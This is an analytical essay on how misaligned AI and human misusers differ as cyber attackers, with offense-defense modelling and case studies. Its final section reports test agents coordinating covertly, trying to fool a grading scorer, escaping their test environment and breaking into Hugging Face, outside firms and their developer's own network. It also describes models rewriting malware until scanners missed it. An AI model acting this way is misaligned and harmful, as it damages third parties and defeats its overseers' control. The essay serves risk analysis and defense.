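# Human misusers and misaligned AI as cyber attackers: how the case for defense changes

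## The two kinds of attacker and what they have in common

Cybersecurity means keeping intruders out of computer systems and limiting the damage when they get in. For most of its history, defenders could assume that the intruder was a person. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) traces several of their expectations to that assumption. Defenders expect an intrusion to unfold over hours or days, to pass through its stages in order, and to leave patterns of behavior that help an investigator identify the culprit.

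AI models now do much of the work of both cyber attack and defense, mostly but not always under human direction. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats the break-in as evidence that AI agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed.

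Many people who study AI and cybersecurity expect AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers. They usually assume the attacker is a criminal or a government using a model that defenders can also get. If the attacker is instead a model acting against its developer's wishes, several things change at once, which makes it hard to tell which change weakens the argument.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

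A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's files or run commands on a stranger's machine. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. A patch is a change that removes a vulnerability. It protects only machines whose owners have installed it, so a flaw can stay open in a hospital for months after the software's maker has fixed it. Publishing a patch also gives attackers a hint about where the flaw was. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes racing to exploit newly patched flaws as a habit of opportunistic criminals.

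What an attacker wants most is a vulnerability that the attacker has found and the defender has not found or not fixed: an attacker-only flaw. (The trade's own term, "zero-day", is narrower. It covers flaws for which no patch exists yet, and leaves out the ones that the defender simply hasn't got round to.)

AI models are good at finding such flaws. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for automated security tools held by DARPA, the US defense research agency. One AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organizers had planted in real software, along with some that were already there. Attackers and defenders need largely the same skills to find a vulnerability, which an attacker can then exploit and a defender can patch.

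Finding flaws is only one stage of an attack. An intruder also has to scout for targets, get in, stay in undetected, and steal or destroy whatever the attack was for. AI helps at every stage. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products recognized its malicious software. When one did, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the software until no product flagged it. Defenders used to gain time by teaching their products to spot a new tool, but in principle, attackers can eliminate that gain by repeating this process.

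Defenders automate too, but some of their work is hard to automate. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects attackers to gain first, because AI reduces the number of steps needed for reconnaissance and finding flaws, while defenders must still check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything that people rely on. It also says that AI could shift the advantage to defenders over the longer term, given sustained investment.

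Arguments of this sort are about the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. The idea comes from international relations, where Robert Jervis proposed it in 1978 to judge how likely states are to fight. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists other meanings the term has since been given, including the damage attacks do, the leverage a small country can get over a large one, and the inconvenience of security, such as having to remember thirty passwords. Lohn doubts that any one definition would serve all these purposes. Cost at least allows a comparison between very different attackers, but nobody measures it well. Lohn mentions estimates of the cost of an offensive operation that differ by six orders of magnitude, so it is safer to argue about which way AI moves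 the balance than about who is ahead.

### Misuse and misalignment

A human misuser is a person, criminal group or state that directs an AI model to carry out cyberattacks. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer and users did not want.

Human misusers have left a far longer record than misaligned AI. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic caught suspected state groups, extortionists and politically motivated individuals using Claude to break into other people's systems. In most of these operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated the steps, while people picked the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. The share of the work a model does is therefore a poor guide to whether the attacker is a human misuser or a misaligned AI. In a 2025 campaign that Csernatoni and Pawlak describe, Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the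 work for a group that Anthropic believes is Chinese and state-sponsored. This was still human misuse, because people in the group had decided whom to attack.

In the definition of a misaligned model, means matter as much as aims, because a model can pursue exactly the aim its user gave it and still break into a stranger's server to achieve it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who intentionally instructs the system to cause harm the developer did not intend. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI, which knowingly causes harm the developer did not intend. The paper sorts cases by who has the bad intent because the remedies differ. The remedy for misuse is to keep bad people away from dangerous capabilities, and the remedy for misalignment is to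 train the model better and treat it as an untrusted insider in case the training fails. The paper classes harm that a system causes unknowingly as a mistake.

Applied to cyberattacks, these definitions give a couple of odd results. Both measure harm against the developer's intent. A government that trains its own hacking model and uses it as planned therefore commits no misuse in this sense, and its model is not misaligned either, which would be little comfort to the victims. (It is a human misuser under the definition given above.)

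Whether an attack counts as misalignment also depends on what "knowingly" means. Anthropic has described security tests in which the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it with a live connection. An attack on a real company looks like a mistake if the model believed the testers, but like misalignment if it had good evidence to the contrary and carried on. Telling the two apart requires a close reading of the model's actions and reasoning. Shah and colleagues define "knowing" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias that a model has picked up in training, which makes borderline cases more likely to count as misalignment.

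They also accept that a single event can involve both kinds of attacker. Their example is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

### How existing studies classify attackers

Most lists of attackers contain only people. Lohn uses the same list as the Canadian government and IBM: states, cybercriminals, terrorists, hacktivists (who attack for a political or social cause), thrill seekers and insiders. When he discusses alignment as one of AI's weaknesses, he is concerned about a tool that misreads what its user wants. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), who argue that defenders need their own offensive AI agents to keep up, describe a more specific attacker. This attacker wants money, uses the best AI agents through a provider's service or runs them locally, and has neither a state's capabilities nor privileged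 access.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds automated actors to the usual criminals, states and insiders, and says that their operator "may be none of the above". But its table lists an automated actor's motive as that of its operator, so it still assumes there is an operator.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, put misaligned AI in the same table as states, insiders and terrorists. Their subject is secret tampering with AI models, which is narrower than cyberattack in general, but two of their entries apply to both. They rate the technical skill of states as very high and that of terrorists as moderate, whereas the skill of a misaligned AI "varies by model capability". They also list the same means of access for a misaligned AI as for a human insider, which is direct internal access to the infrastructure and data a developer uses to train its models.

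Bengio and colleagues discuss cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, but if a model breaks into a system without a human telling it to, the attack belongs under both. The division was reasonable in February 2026, when they could still write that nobody had reported an attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish.

### Three questions inside one

These classifications differ because "human or AI?" combines three questions: who chose the goal, how strong the attacker's model is compared with the defender's, and where the model runs.

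A model doesn't need an inner life to choose a goal. For security purposes, it has chosen a goal when the goal came out of its training and circumstances and no human asked for it. Irregular, an AI security company, distinguishes an agent that an outsider has hijacked, for instance through instructions hidden in text the agent reads, from an agent that becomes a threat actor by itself. The hijacked agent serves a human, though not the one who deployed it. What Banerjee and Aarne call a secret loyalty is harder to classify. Someone tampers with a model's training so that it schemes on that person's behalf across a wide range of situations, without waiting for instructions. Banerjee and Aarne judge that models at the time of writing lacked the awareness and agency for this but might soon have them. A human chose the goal, but the developer never wanted it and the model pursues it alone, so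 the attack involves both a human misuser and a misaligned model.

Even if better alignment stopped AI systems from attacking on their own, human misusers would remain a threat. A model that does whatever its holder wants will also obey someone who steals it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that aligned systems still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk.

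A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, whether or not it has been released. An unreleased model runs only inside the company that built it. An open-weight model has published parameters, so anyone can run it on their own machines. The capability gap is the difference between the attacker's model and the defender's, measured in skill or in months of progress.

That gap depends on which defender one means. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it first to a group of firms and organizations that maintain critical software. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that in June it extended access to another 150 organizations in fifteen countries. During those months the same criminal could have faced a stronger model than his own at one company and no AI at all at another. The misusers in Anthropic's threat report used Haiku,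 Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. This is decent evidence that human attackers have often had to work with less than the best models, although it covers only one company's services and the people that company caught.

Lohn points out that a gap in skill doesn't always decide the outcome. A weaker model may win if it is cheap and volume matters, or if it is fast and speed matters. A better model brings no advantage when the task is easy enough, and an attacker who already has a stolen password has little need for a frontier model.

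Where the model runs determines who can watch it and who can turn it off. On a public service, the provider applies safeguards such as refusals, filters and account checks to prevent harmful use. These let some misuse through. One extortionist in Anthropic's report worked for about three weeks with an access key stolen from a victim, so the misuse came from a genuine account. Still, a provider can close an account once it notices the misuse. When an attacker runs an open-weight or stolen model on their own machines, there is no provider to refuse requests.

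The developer's own network is the strangest of the three places, because the developer nominally controls every machine there but may have switched off the safeguards to find out what the model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran the tests that went wrong in 2026 with weaker safeguards than their released models have. A model in that position also resembles an insider. Lohn notes that human insiders can do great damage with modest skill because of the access they start with.

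Lohn distinguishes three levels of access to advanced AI: a few organizations control it tightly, they sell it widely with only limited control over its use, or it has spread so far that nobody can restrict it. These levels describe human access well, but a misaligned model has no obvious place among them because it needs nobody's permission to use its own abilities. Tight control of an unreleased model therefore keeps it from nearly every human misuser but doesn't restrict the model's access to its own abilities.

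A further complication for both strength and place is that the attacker may come from the same model family as the defender's tools, meaning they share a base model, training data or training methods. A security tool that is itself misaligned could do harm by withholding, which means deliberately failing to report or fix something it has found.

### Six cases

| Case | Who chose the goal | Attacker's model compared with the defender's | Where the model runs |
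|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal with a public model | The criminal | Equal, if the defender uses the same model; weaker, if the defender has early access to a better one | The provider's public service |
| State that has stolen an unreleased model | The state | Stronger than anything outside the company that built it | The state's own machines |
| Employee misusing an unreleased model | The employee | Stronger than outsiders have; equal to what the developer has | The developer's network |
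| Misaligned open-weight model | The model | Weaker, as long as the strongest models stay closed | Any machine on which someone has installed it |
| Misaligned unreleased model | The model | Possibly stronger than anything outsiders have | The developer's network, unless it gets out |
| Model with a legitimate task that attacks outsiders to complete it | A human chose the task, the model chose the attack | Anything from weak to the strongest in existence | Wherever the task runs, which may be a public service or the developer's network |

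A misaligned AI is not necessarily better armed than a human attacker. The state with the stolen model is about as well armed as an attacker can be, though nothing about it is misaligned, while the misaligned open-weight model may be less capable than software that any large bank can buy. The assumption that a misaligned model is better armed is still often fair, because the strongest models spend some time inside the companies that build them before anyone else can use them, and a misaligned model among them would have a head start on every outside defender. But that advantage comes from the head start, which a thief or a disloyal employee could also have.

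The table's last two columns are nearly the same for the employee and the misaligned unreleased model. The two attackers differ in who chose the goal, and so in what might deter them, because the employee can go to prison. A defense that relies only on monitoring the developer's network should in principle work against both, if the monitors can keep up with the activity.

A model that attacks while doing a legitimate task is the hardest case to classify as either human misuse or misaligned AI. Its user wanted something harmless, or at least permitted, and may learn of the attack from the victim. The user and the model each chose part of the goal. This is also the case with real examples from 2026, so it can't be dismissed as a curiosity.

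The several premises of the case for defense depend on different columns of the table. The premise that defenders can use the same models as attackers depends on relative strength, and the theft of an unreleased model would undermine it as surely as misalignment would. The premise that providers can refuse and ban attackers depends on where the model runs. The premise that attackers want money and fear arrest depends on who chose the goal. Misalignment as such therefore poses no special problem for a premise that depends only on relative strength or on where the model runs.

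## The argument that AI will favor defenders

The case for defense starts from a simple difference between the two sides. A flaw is useful to an attacker only until someone fixes it, whereas a defender who fixes it is rid of it for good. If AI makes flaws cheap to find, defenders should eventually clear them out of their software and leave attackers with nothing to exploit. The argument needs five premises to get there:

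1. A system has a finite number of flaws.
2. Defenders can search for those flaws with tools at least as good as the attacker's, and before the attacker does.
3. The defenders' tools report and fix what they find.
4. The owners of the affected machines install the patches in time.
5. Cost, the risk of detection and the fear of punishment limit what attackers do.

If any of premises 1 to 4 is false, attackers will still have software flaws to use. Premise 5 covers attackers who still have a way in, either because the cleanup is unfinished or because they never needed a software flaw, as with a stolen password.

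In short, the argument is that good AI will stop bad AI. OpenAI came close to saying so in October 2026, after security researchers using its models found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language that some 70% of websites run on. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch flaws on that scale before criminals do, and called this a "Defender's Window". That term implies a temporary advantage, so it is a more careful claim than the slogan. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to subsidize access to its cybersecurity program for defenders with few resources, which suggests that it doesn't expect premise 2 to come true without help.

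### Why more searching helps attackers first

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) worked out what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. For example, attackers can go around a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much. While there are gaps, extra spending by both sides tends to help the attacker, who has more troops to send through them, but once the defender has covered nearly the whole border, further spending by both helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive", and find it in models of both ground invasions and the search for software flaws.

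In the software model, the attacker is anyone looking for unknown flaws in a particular system, and the defender is everyone with an interest in patching it, taken together. The attacker succeeds by finding a flaw that nobody on the defending side has found. The model makes three simplifying assumptions: the flaws the two sides find are uncorrelated, no new flaws appear during the period, and the number of flaws each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until no flaws are left.

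Let N be the number of flaws, A the attacker's effort and D the defender's, in units such that one unit of effort buys one expected discovery. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker has found is then

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed N. The fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed.

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can still use almost every flaw it finds. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defensive searching does little good, because attackers would probably never have found the flaws that defenders fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this for low levels of effort and mention a later study of rediscovery that supports it, though not conclusively. But because the number of flaws is finite, a defender who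 keeps searching eventually leaves very few that only the attacker finds.

More investment by both sides doesn't always favor defense in the end. Some interceptor missiles always miss, and a ship that fired enough to fill the sky would have to keep them from hitting each other. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think that more missiles on both sides would probably mean more hits on the ship. Software is different if attackers can't use a flaw once the defender has found it. The model assumes they can't, so it also assumes premise 3 (the tools report and fix what they find) and premise 4 (the owners install the patches in time) without testing either.

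### A worked example with 100 flaws

Suppose that the attacker finds any given flaw with probability a and the defender finds it with probability d. The flaw is attacker-only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it. If the two searches are independent, the probability of that is a × (1 − d), and across all N flaws the expected number of attacker-only flaws is

N × a × (1 − d)

This is Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula with a = A/N and d = D/N. The table applies it to a system with 100 flaws and two equally skilled sides. The last column also accounts for flaws that defenders know about but don't close in time, which their model leaves out.

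| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker-only flaws if defenders close everything they find | Attacker-only flaws if defenders close half of what they find in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | about 1 | about 50 |

In the middle column, attacker-only flaws rise from 9 to 25 as both sides improve from 10% to 50%, then fall as they improve further. Whether a new generation of AI helps attackers or defenders therefore depends on how many of the flaws both sides could already find, and nobody knows that number for real software.

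The attacker also has to work much harder to get the 9 flaws at 90% than the 9 at 10%, because it must find 90 flaws instead of 10. Garfinkel and Dafoe measure this by dividing the defender's effort by the least effort that would give the attacker a chosen level of success, say one expected attacker-only flaw. At 50%, the defender finds 50 flaws but the attacker needs to find only two, since the defender will on average have missed one of them. The ratio is therefore 25 to 1 in the attacker's favor. At 99%, the attacker must find all 100 flaws to expect one that the defender missed, so the two sides' efforts are about equal.

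An expected number of about one still leaves the defender at risk. If both sides have a 99% success rate, the attacker has a 63% chance of holding at least one flaw that the defender missed. That chance falls below 10% only when both success rates reach about 99.9%. However, an attacker sometimes needs more than one flaw. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, exploited four previously unknown flaws in Windows.

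If defenders close in time only half of the flaws they find, as in the last column, the balance never shifts toward defense. Attacker-only flaws keep rising until the attacker has half of all flaws. In general, if defenders close a share p of the flaws they find, the number of attacker-only flaws peaks when each side has found a fraction 1/(2p) of the total. If p is one half or less, that number doesn't fall before both sides have found every flaw. The same advance in AI could therefore favor defense at a bank that installs every patch overnight and offense at a school that installs patches only during the summer holidays.

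All of these figures depend on the independence assumption, which is that the attacker finding a flaw doesn't change the chance that the defender has found it too. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that automation will make this less true, because highly optimized tools may find more of the same flaws than people searching in their own ways. That overlap favors the defender. In the extreme case, two equally skilled sides find exactly the same flaws, and the attacker has none to exploit if the defender patches them in time. But an attacker can reduce the overlap by searching software that defenders neglect.

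### What analysts expect

The number of flaws in a real system isn't fixed, because people keep changing the system. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, expects AI to make the digital world larger and more complex, which gives defenders more to protect. It also notes that AI components are often vulnerable themselves. Garfinkel and Dafoe make their long-run prediction on the condition that defenders find flaws faster than new ones appear.

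Defenders can use AI to search new code for flaws before release, when a fix doesn't have to reach users' machines. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives the example of Google, which used AI to find a bug in the database engine SQLite that human reviewers had missed. The bug never reached a released version. Some hope to go further and use formal verification, which proves mathematically that software has no flaws of a given kind.

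CSET thinks defenders could gain more from AI than attackers, because defenders can put delays and obstacles in an intruder's way. For that to happen, AI would have to reliably take over tasks that currently overwhelm defenders, and defenders would have to keep up with faster discovery of flaws and new attack methods. CSET calls this advantage "far from guaranteed".

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a reason to doubt that having the same AI tools as attackers is enough to protect defenders. The most powerful AI capabilities take more and more computing power to run. A defender who wants to use them everywhere has to pay to run them on every system, while an attacker pays only for the part worth attacking. An attacker and a defender with the same model and similar budgets could therefore have very different chances of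 finding a flaw in that part.

How serious this is depends on the software. For something as widely used as PHP, Garfinkel and Dafoe's collective defender is fairly realistic, because one good audit protects everyone who installs the resulting patch. But nobody outside a company is likely to audit its homemade billing system. Murphy and Stone point out that even customers of very secure suppliers often run enough of their own software to need their own defenses.

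CNAS also argues that unreliable AI hurts defenders more than attackers. A defender's AI agent has failed if it crashes a hospital's servers while trying to patch them, but an extortionist may want the servers to crash.

There is some agreement on timing. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) expect frontier AI to benefit attackers more in the short term, and think a coordinated effort could eventually tip the balance toward defenders. The US National Academies expect the same sequence. This sequence also follows from the model, although both groups reached it mostly by looking at how security work is done. Their forecasts depend on a picture of AI that is now partly out of date. In 2025, Guo and colleagues could still write that most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research settings. They also recommend giving defenders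 early access to new models, a policy that would make premise 2 true.

### A contest between copies of the same model

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between AI attackers and defenders on Hack The Box, an online platform for practicing hacking. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, and all the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.

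The defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of the 46 team attempts, while the attackers got a foothold in only 28.3%. But the defending agents often broke things as they worked, for instance by changing remote-login settings that had nothing wrong with them. They patched a flaw and kept all services running throughout in only 23.9% of attempts, and they did so while also keeping the attackers out in only 15.2%. Neither of these stricter success rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

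Balassone and colleagues take this as evidence of near-parity and as a counterpoint to claims that AI inherently favors attackers. The evidence for parity is weak because 46 attempts are too few to rule out a sizable lead for either side. When defenders had to keep services running, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ranged from a 13.6-point lead for defense to a 22.3-point lead for attack.

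The contest also left out most of what people disagree about. Both sides had the same model at the same time, and a patch took effect as soon as the agent applied it. The study is therefore mainly evidence about premise 3. It suggests that fixing a flaw without breaking anything else is much harder than just fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4 is far behind the models of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date, but defenders still have to keep their services running, a constraint most attackers don't face.

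### Slow patches and cheap attacks

Outside such contests, patching takes much longer. Murphy and Stone describe "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

Two weeks is now a long time to leave a flaw unpatched. In July 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber reported a critical flaw in WordPress, which many people use to build and run websites. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) dates the first clear attempt to exploit it to the night of July 17. Over the next two days researchers used the patch to work out the flaw, and exploit code began to circulate. Searchlight published the full details on July 20. A business that met the two-week standard could still have been exposed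 for most of those two weeks.

Searchlight's own customers were better off because the company had told them about the flaw more than two days before the public advisory and the patch. During that time, there was no collective defender of the kind that Garfinkel and Dafoe assume, because only some defenders knew about the flaw.

Many trailing-edge organizations have got away with weak security because few attackers bothered with them. Murphy and Stone conclude that the cost of skilled labor, rather than a shortage of vulnerable targets, has limited the number of attacks. Attackers don't carry out attacks that cost more than they are likely to bring in. Many people with the right skills prefer a well-paid software job, and fear of prison deters others who might have profited.

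AI lowers the cost of an attack. Suppose that breaking into a small firm takes $5,000 of skilled work and brings in $1,000 on average, so that a criminal would expect to lose money. If an AI agent can do the work for $50, the firm becomes worth attacking even though its defenses haven't changed. The part of premise 5 about cost is therefore becoming less true of human attackers too.

The threat of punishment may also weaken. Murphy and Stone say investigators have succeeded in identifying attackers largely because of human traces, such as habits in how exploits are designed. An attack carried out mostly by AI may contain fewer of these traces.

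### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The two PHP flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, tested nearly every premise within a few months. They let an attacker who hasn't logged in run code on almost any server that uses PHP. Constantin reports that the security firm Calif found the first in August 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit of PHP's source code that OpenAI paid for. Google's Wiz team found the flaws independently some weeks later, using the same OpenAI model together with Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own.

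This seems to fit premise 2, since defenders searched with good tools and found the flaws first. But Calif used only models that anyone could get, so a criminal with the same idea might have found the flaws too. Calif thought that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model, and that no model could yet find every bug from simple prompts. The repeat discovery also fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's suspicion that automated searches overlap, though one case can't establish it.

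The history of these flaws gives less support to premise 3. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, writes that researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024. Nobody could exploit them at the time, so they stayed unfixed until Calif used AI to help build working exploits. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that PHP's small team of maintainers had known of the problem. Even a tool that reports every bug it finds won't improve security if the people who receive the reports think the bugs are harmless. They may be right at the time, but a bug that no attacker can exploit becomes a vulnerability once attackers are skilled enough, so the number of flaws that matter grows with the skill of the best attacker.

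TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes how a leak broke an embargo and turned a routine patch into an emergency. The EU's and Britain's cybersecurity agencies advised organizations to take systems offline, and websites went offline before PHP released its patches on October 21. Going offline stops an attack but is expensive, so the leak alone moved the offense-defense balance toward offense.

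Someone may have been trying to use the flaws before that. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17. According to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026), Amazon recorded an attempt that day but couldn't tell whether it would have worked on a real system. Mass activity began shortly after the patches came out, while many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

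The feared wave of break-ins had not come by October 26, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One group of decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Attackers had succeeded 35 times on another group, which its owner had deliberately set up to make the attack easy. Nobody had publicly confirmed a successful attack on a real organization, and the security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a statement linking one such attack to the flaws. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had breached a network with US government ties, after PHP2Shell exploits hit targets in four countries.

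Defense mostly held, but it is hard to say why. Patching and shutdowns presumably helped, as did the difficulty of making an exploit work on servers with different configurations. Yet the security firm Trail of Bits had built, but didn't publish, an exploit that its chief executive described as working against ordinary configurations under normal load. If that description is accurate, the skill needed for mass exploitation already existed in October 2026, and the outcome depended partly on who had it. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the emergency had been real or an overreaction.

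Flaws are still turning up in PHP, too. On November 19, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported fixes for seven more that let attackers run code on a server. One of them existed because the PHP2Shell patch was incomplete.

### What each premise assumes about the attacker

| Premise | What it assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1. The number of flaws is finite | Nothing, although a more skilled attacker can exploit more of them |
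| 2. Defenders search first, with tools at least as good | The attacker has no stronger model and no earlier access to one |
| 3. The defenders' tools report and fix what they find | The attacker has no influence over those tools |
| 4. Owners install patches in time | The attacker needs longer to exploit a flaw than owners need to patch it |
| 5. Cost, detection and punishment limit attackers | The attacker has to pay for the work, can't easily hide and has something to lose |

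Only premise 5 assumes that the attacker is a person or works for one, so if the attacker is a misaligned model, at least the part about punishment needs a new justification.

Premise 4 is already in trouble against human attackers. A faster attacker of any kind makes it worse.

Premise 3 seems most likely to hold when the attacker is a criminal, because criminals usually don't help build the defender's tools. If the attacker is a misaligned model, the defender's security tool may be from the same model family or even be the same model.

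## Models that broke into real companies in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their models had broken into outside organizations during security tests. The tests were hacking exercises that had nothing to do with those organizations. The July intrusion into Hugging Face is the best documented case, because the victim, the developer and a team of outside investigators have each published an account.

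### How a security test became an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a working exploit. In each task, an AI agent receives a target program and must retrieve a secret string, called a flag, by using one particular vulnerability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in isolated environments, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

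Many of the tasks may have had no solution. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's own testing. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with its safeguards on. These shares come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

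Beginning July 7, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On July 8, some began leaving messages for each other through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, and by July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work and gave each other assignments. Some ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others.

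Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task without exploiting anything. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them spent days trying to fool that scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the computed flags.

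That work led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents.

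### What the agents reached

On July 10 an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the public internet, and posted them to the message board. Early the next morning the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal information. That afternoon agents began running their own commands on those servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from having access to a single worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

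By OpenAI's count, the models ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials and limited internal data. On July 13 they modified a private repository and proposed a change to the code, but nobody merged it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its platform. The company also checked the software it distributes and found it clean. Anyone who tampered with those files could have reached many of the people who download them. When the disclosure was published, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data. OpenAI later reported that an agent had downloaded a private file from a user's account.

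The agents used other organizations' systems along the way, including an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. They also attacked OpenAI itself. On July 19, agents took control of a machine in its research network by adapting a public exploit for a recent Linux flaw. Premise 4 of the case for defense, that owners install patches in time, had therefore failed inside a leading AI company. The same day, a different unreleased model regained administrator access to the package service using material that earlier agents had left behind, so the behavior wasn't confined to the two models that attacked Hugging Face.

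Activity in the attack on Hugging Face had fallen a long way before the defenders ended it. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some external process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, and nobody knows how the defenders would have fared against the full group.

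### How Hugging Face responded

An AI model that Hugging Face used to sort its security alerts flagged the intrusion. That was a success for AI-assisted defense, but it came late. July 11 was a Saturday, and Hugging Face dates the detection to the following week. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that the alert for this intrusion took longer.

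Hugging Face then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried frontier models from commercial providers. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems during this analysis. Agents using GLM-5.2 reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected.

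The attacker was therefore working without the kind of safeguard that blocked the defender. Hugging Face could pay for frontier models but couldn't use them for this job when it needed them. Providers have since expanded programs that give vetted defenders fuller access. GLM-5.2 did well as a substitute, although reading the logs of an attack is easier than stopping one, and the intruder had already been inside for days.

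When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out, but not which model the agents used. It suggested, wrongly, that the model was either a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight one without restrictions. Either would have fit a human misuser. The company also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, which was sensible but presupposes a person to catch.

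### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the attack, shut it down and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network set off an alert. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI told the public the next day.

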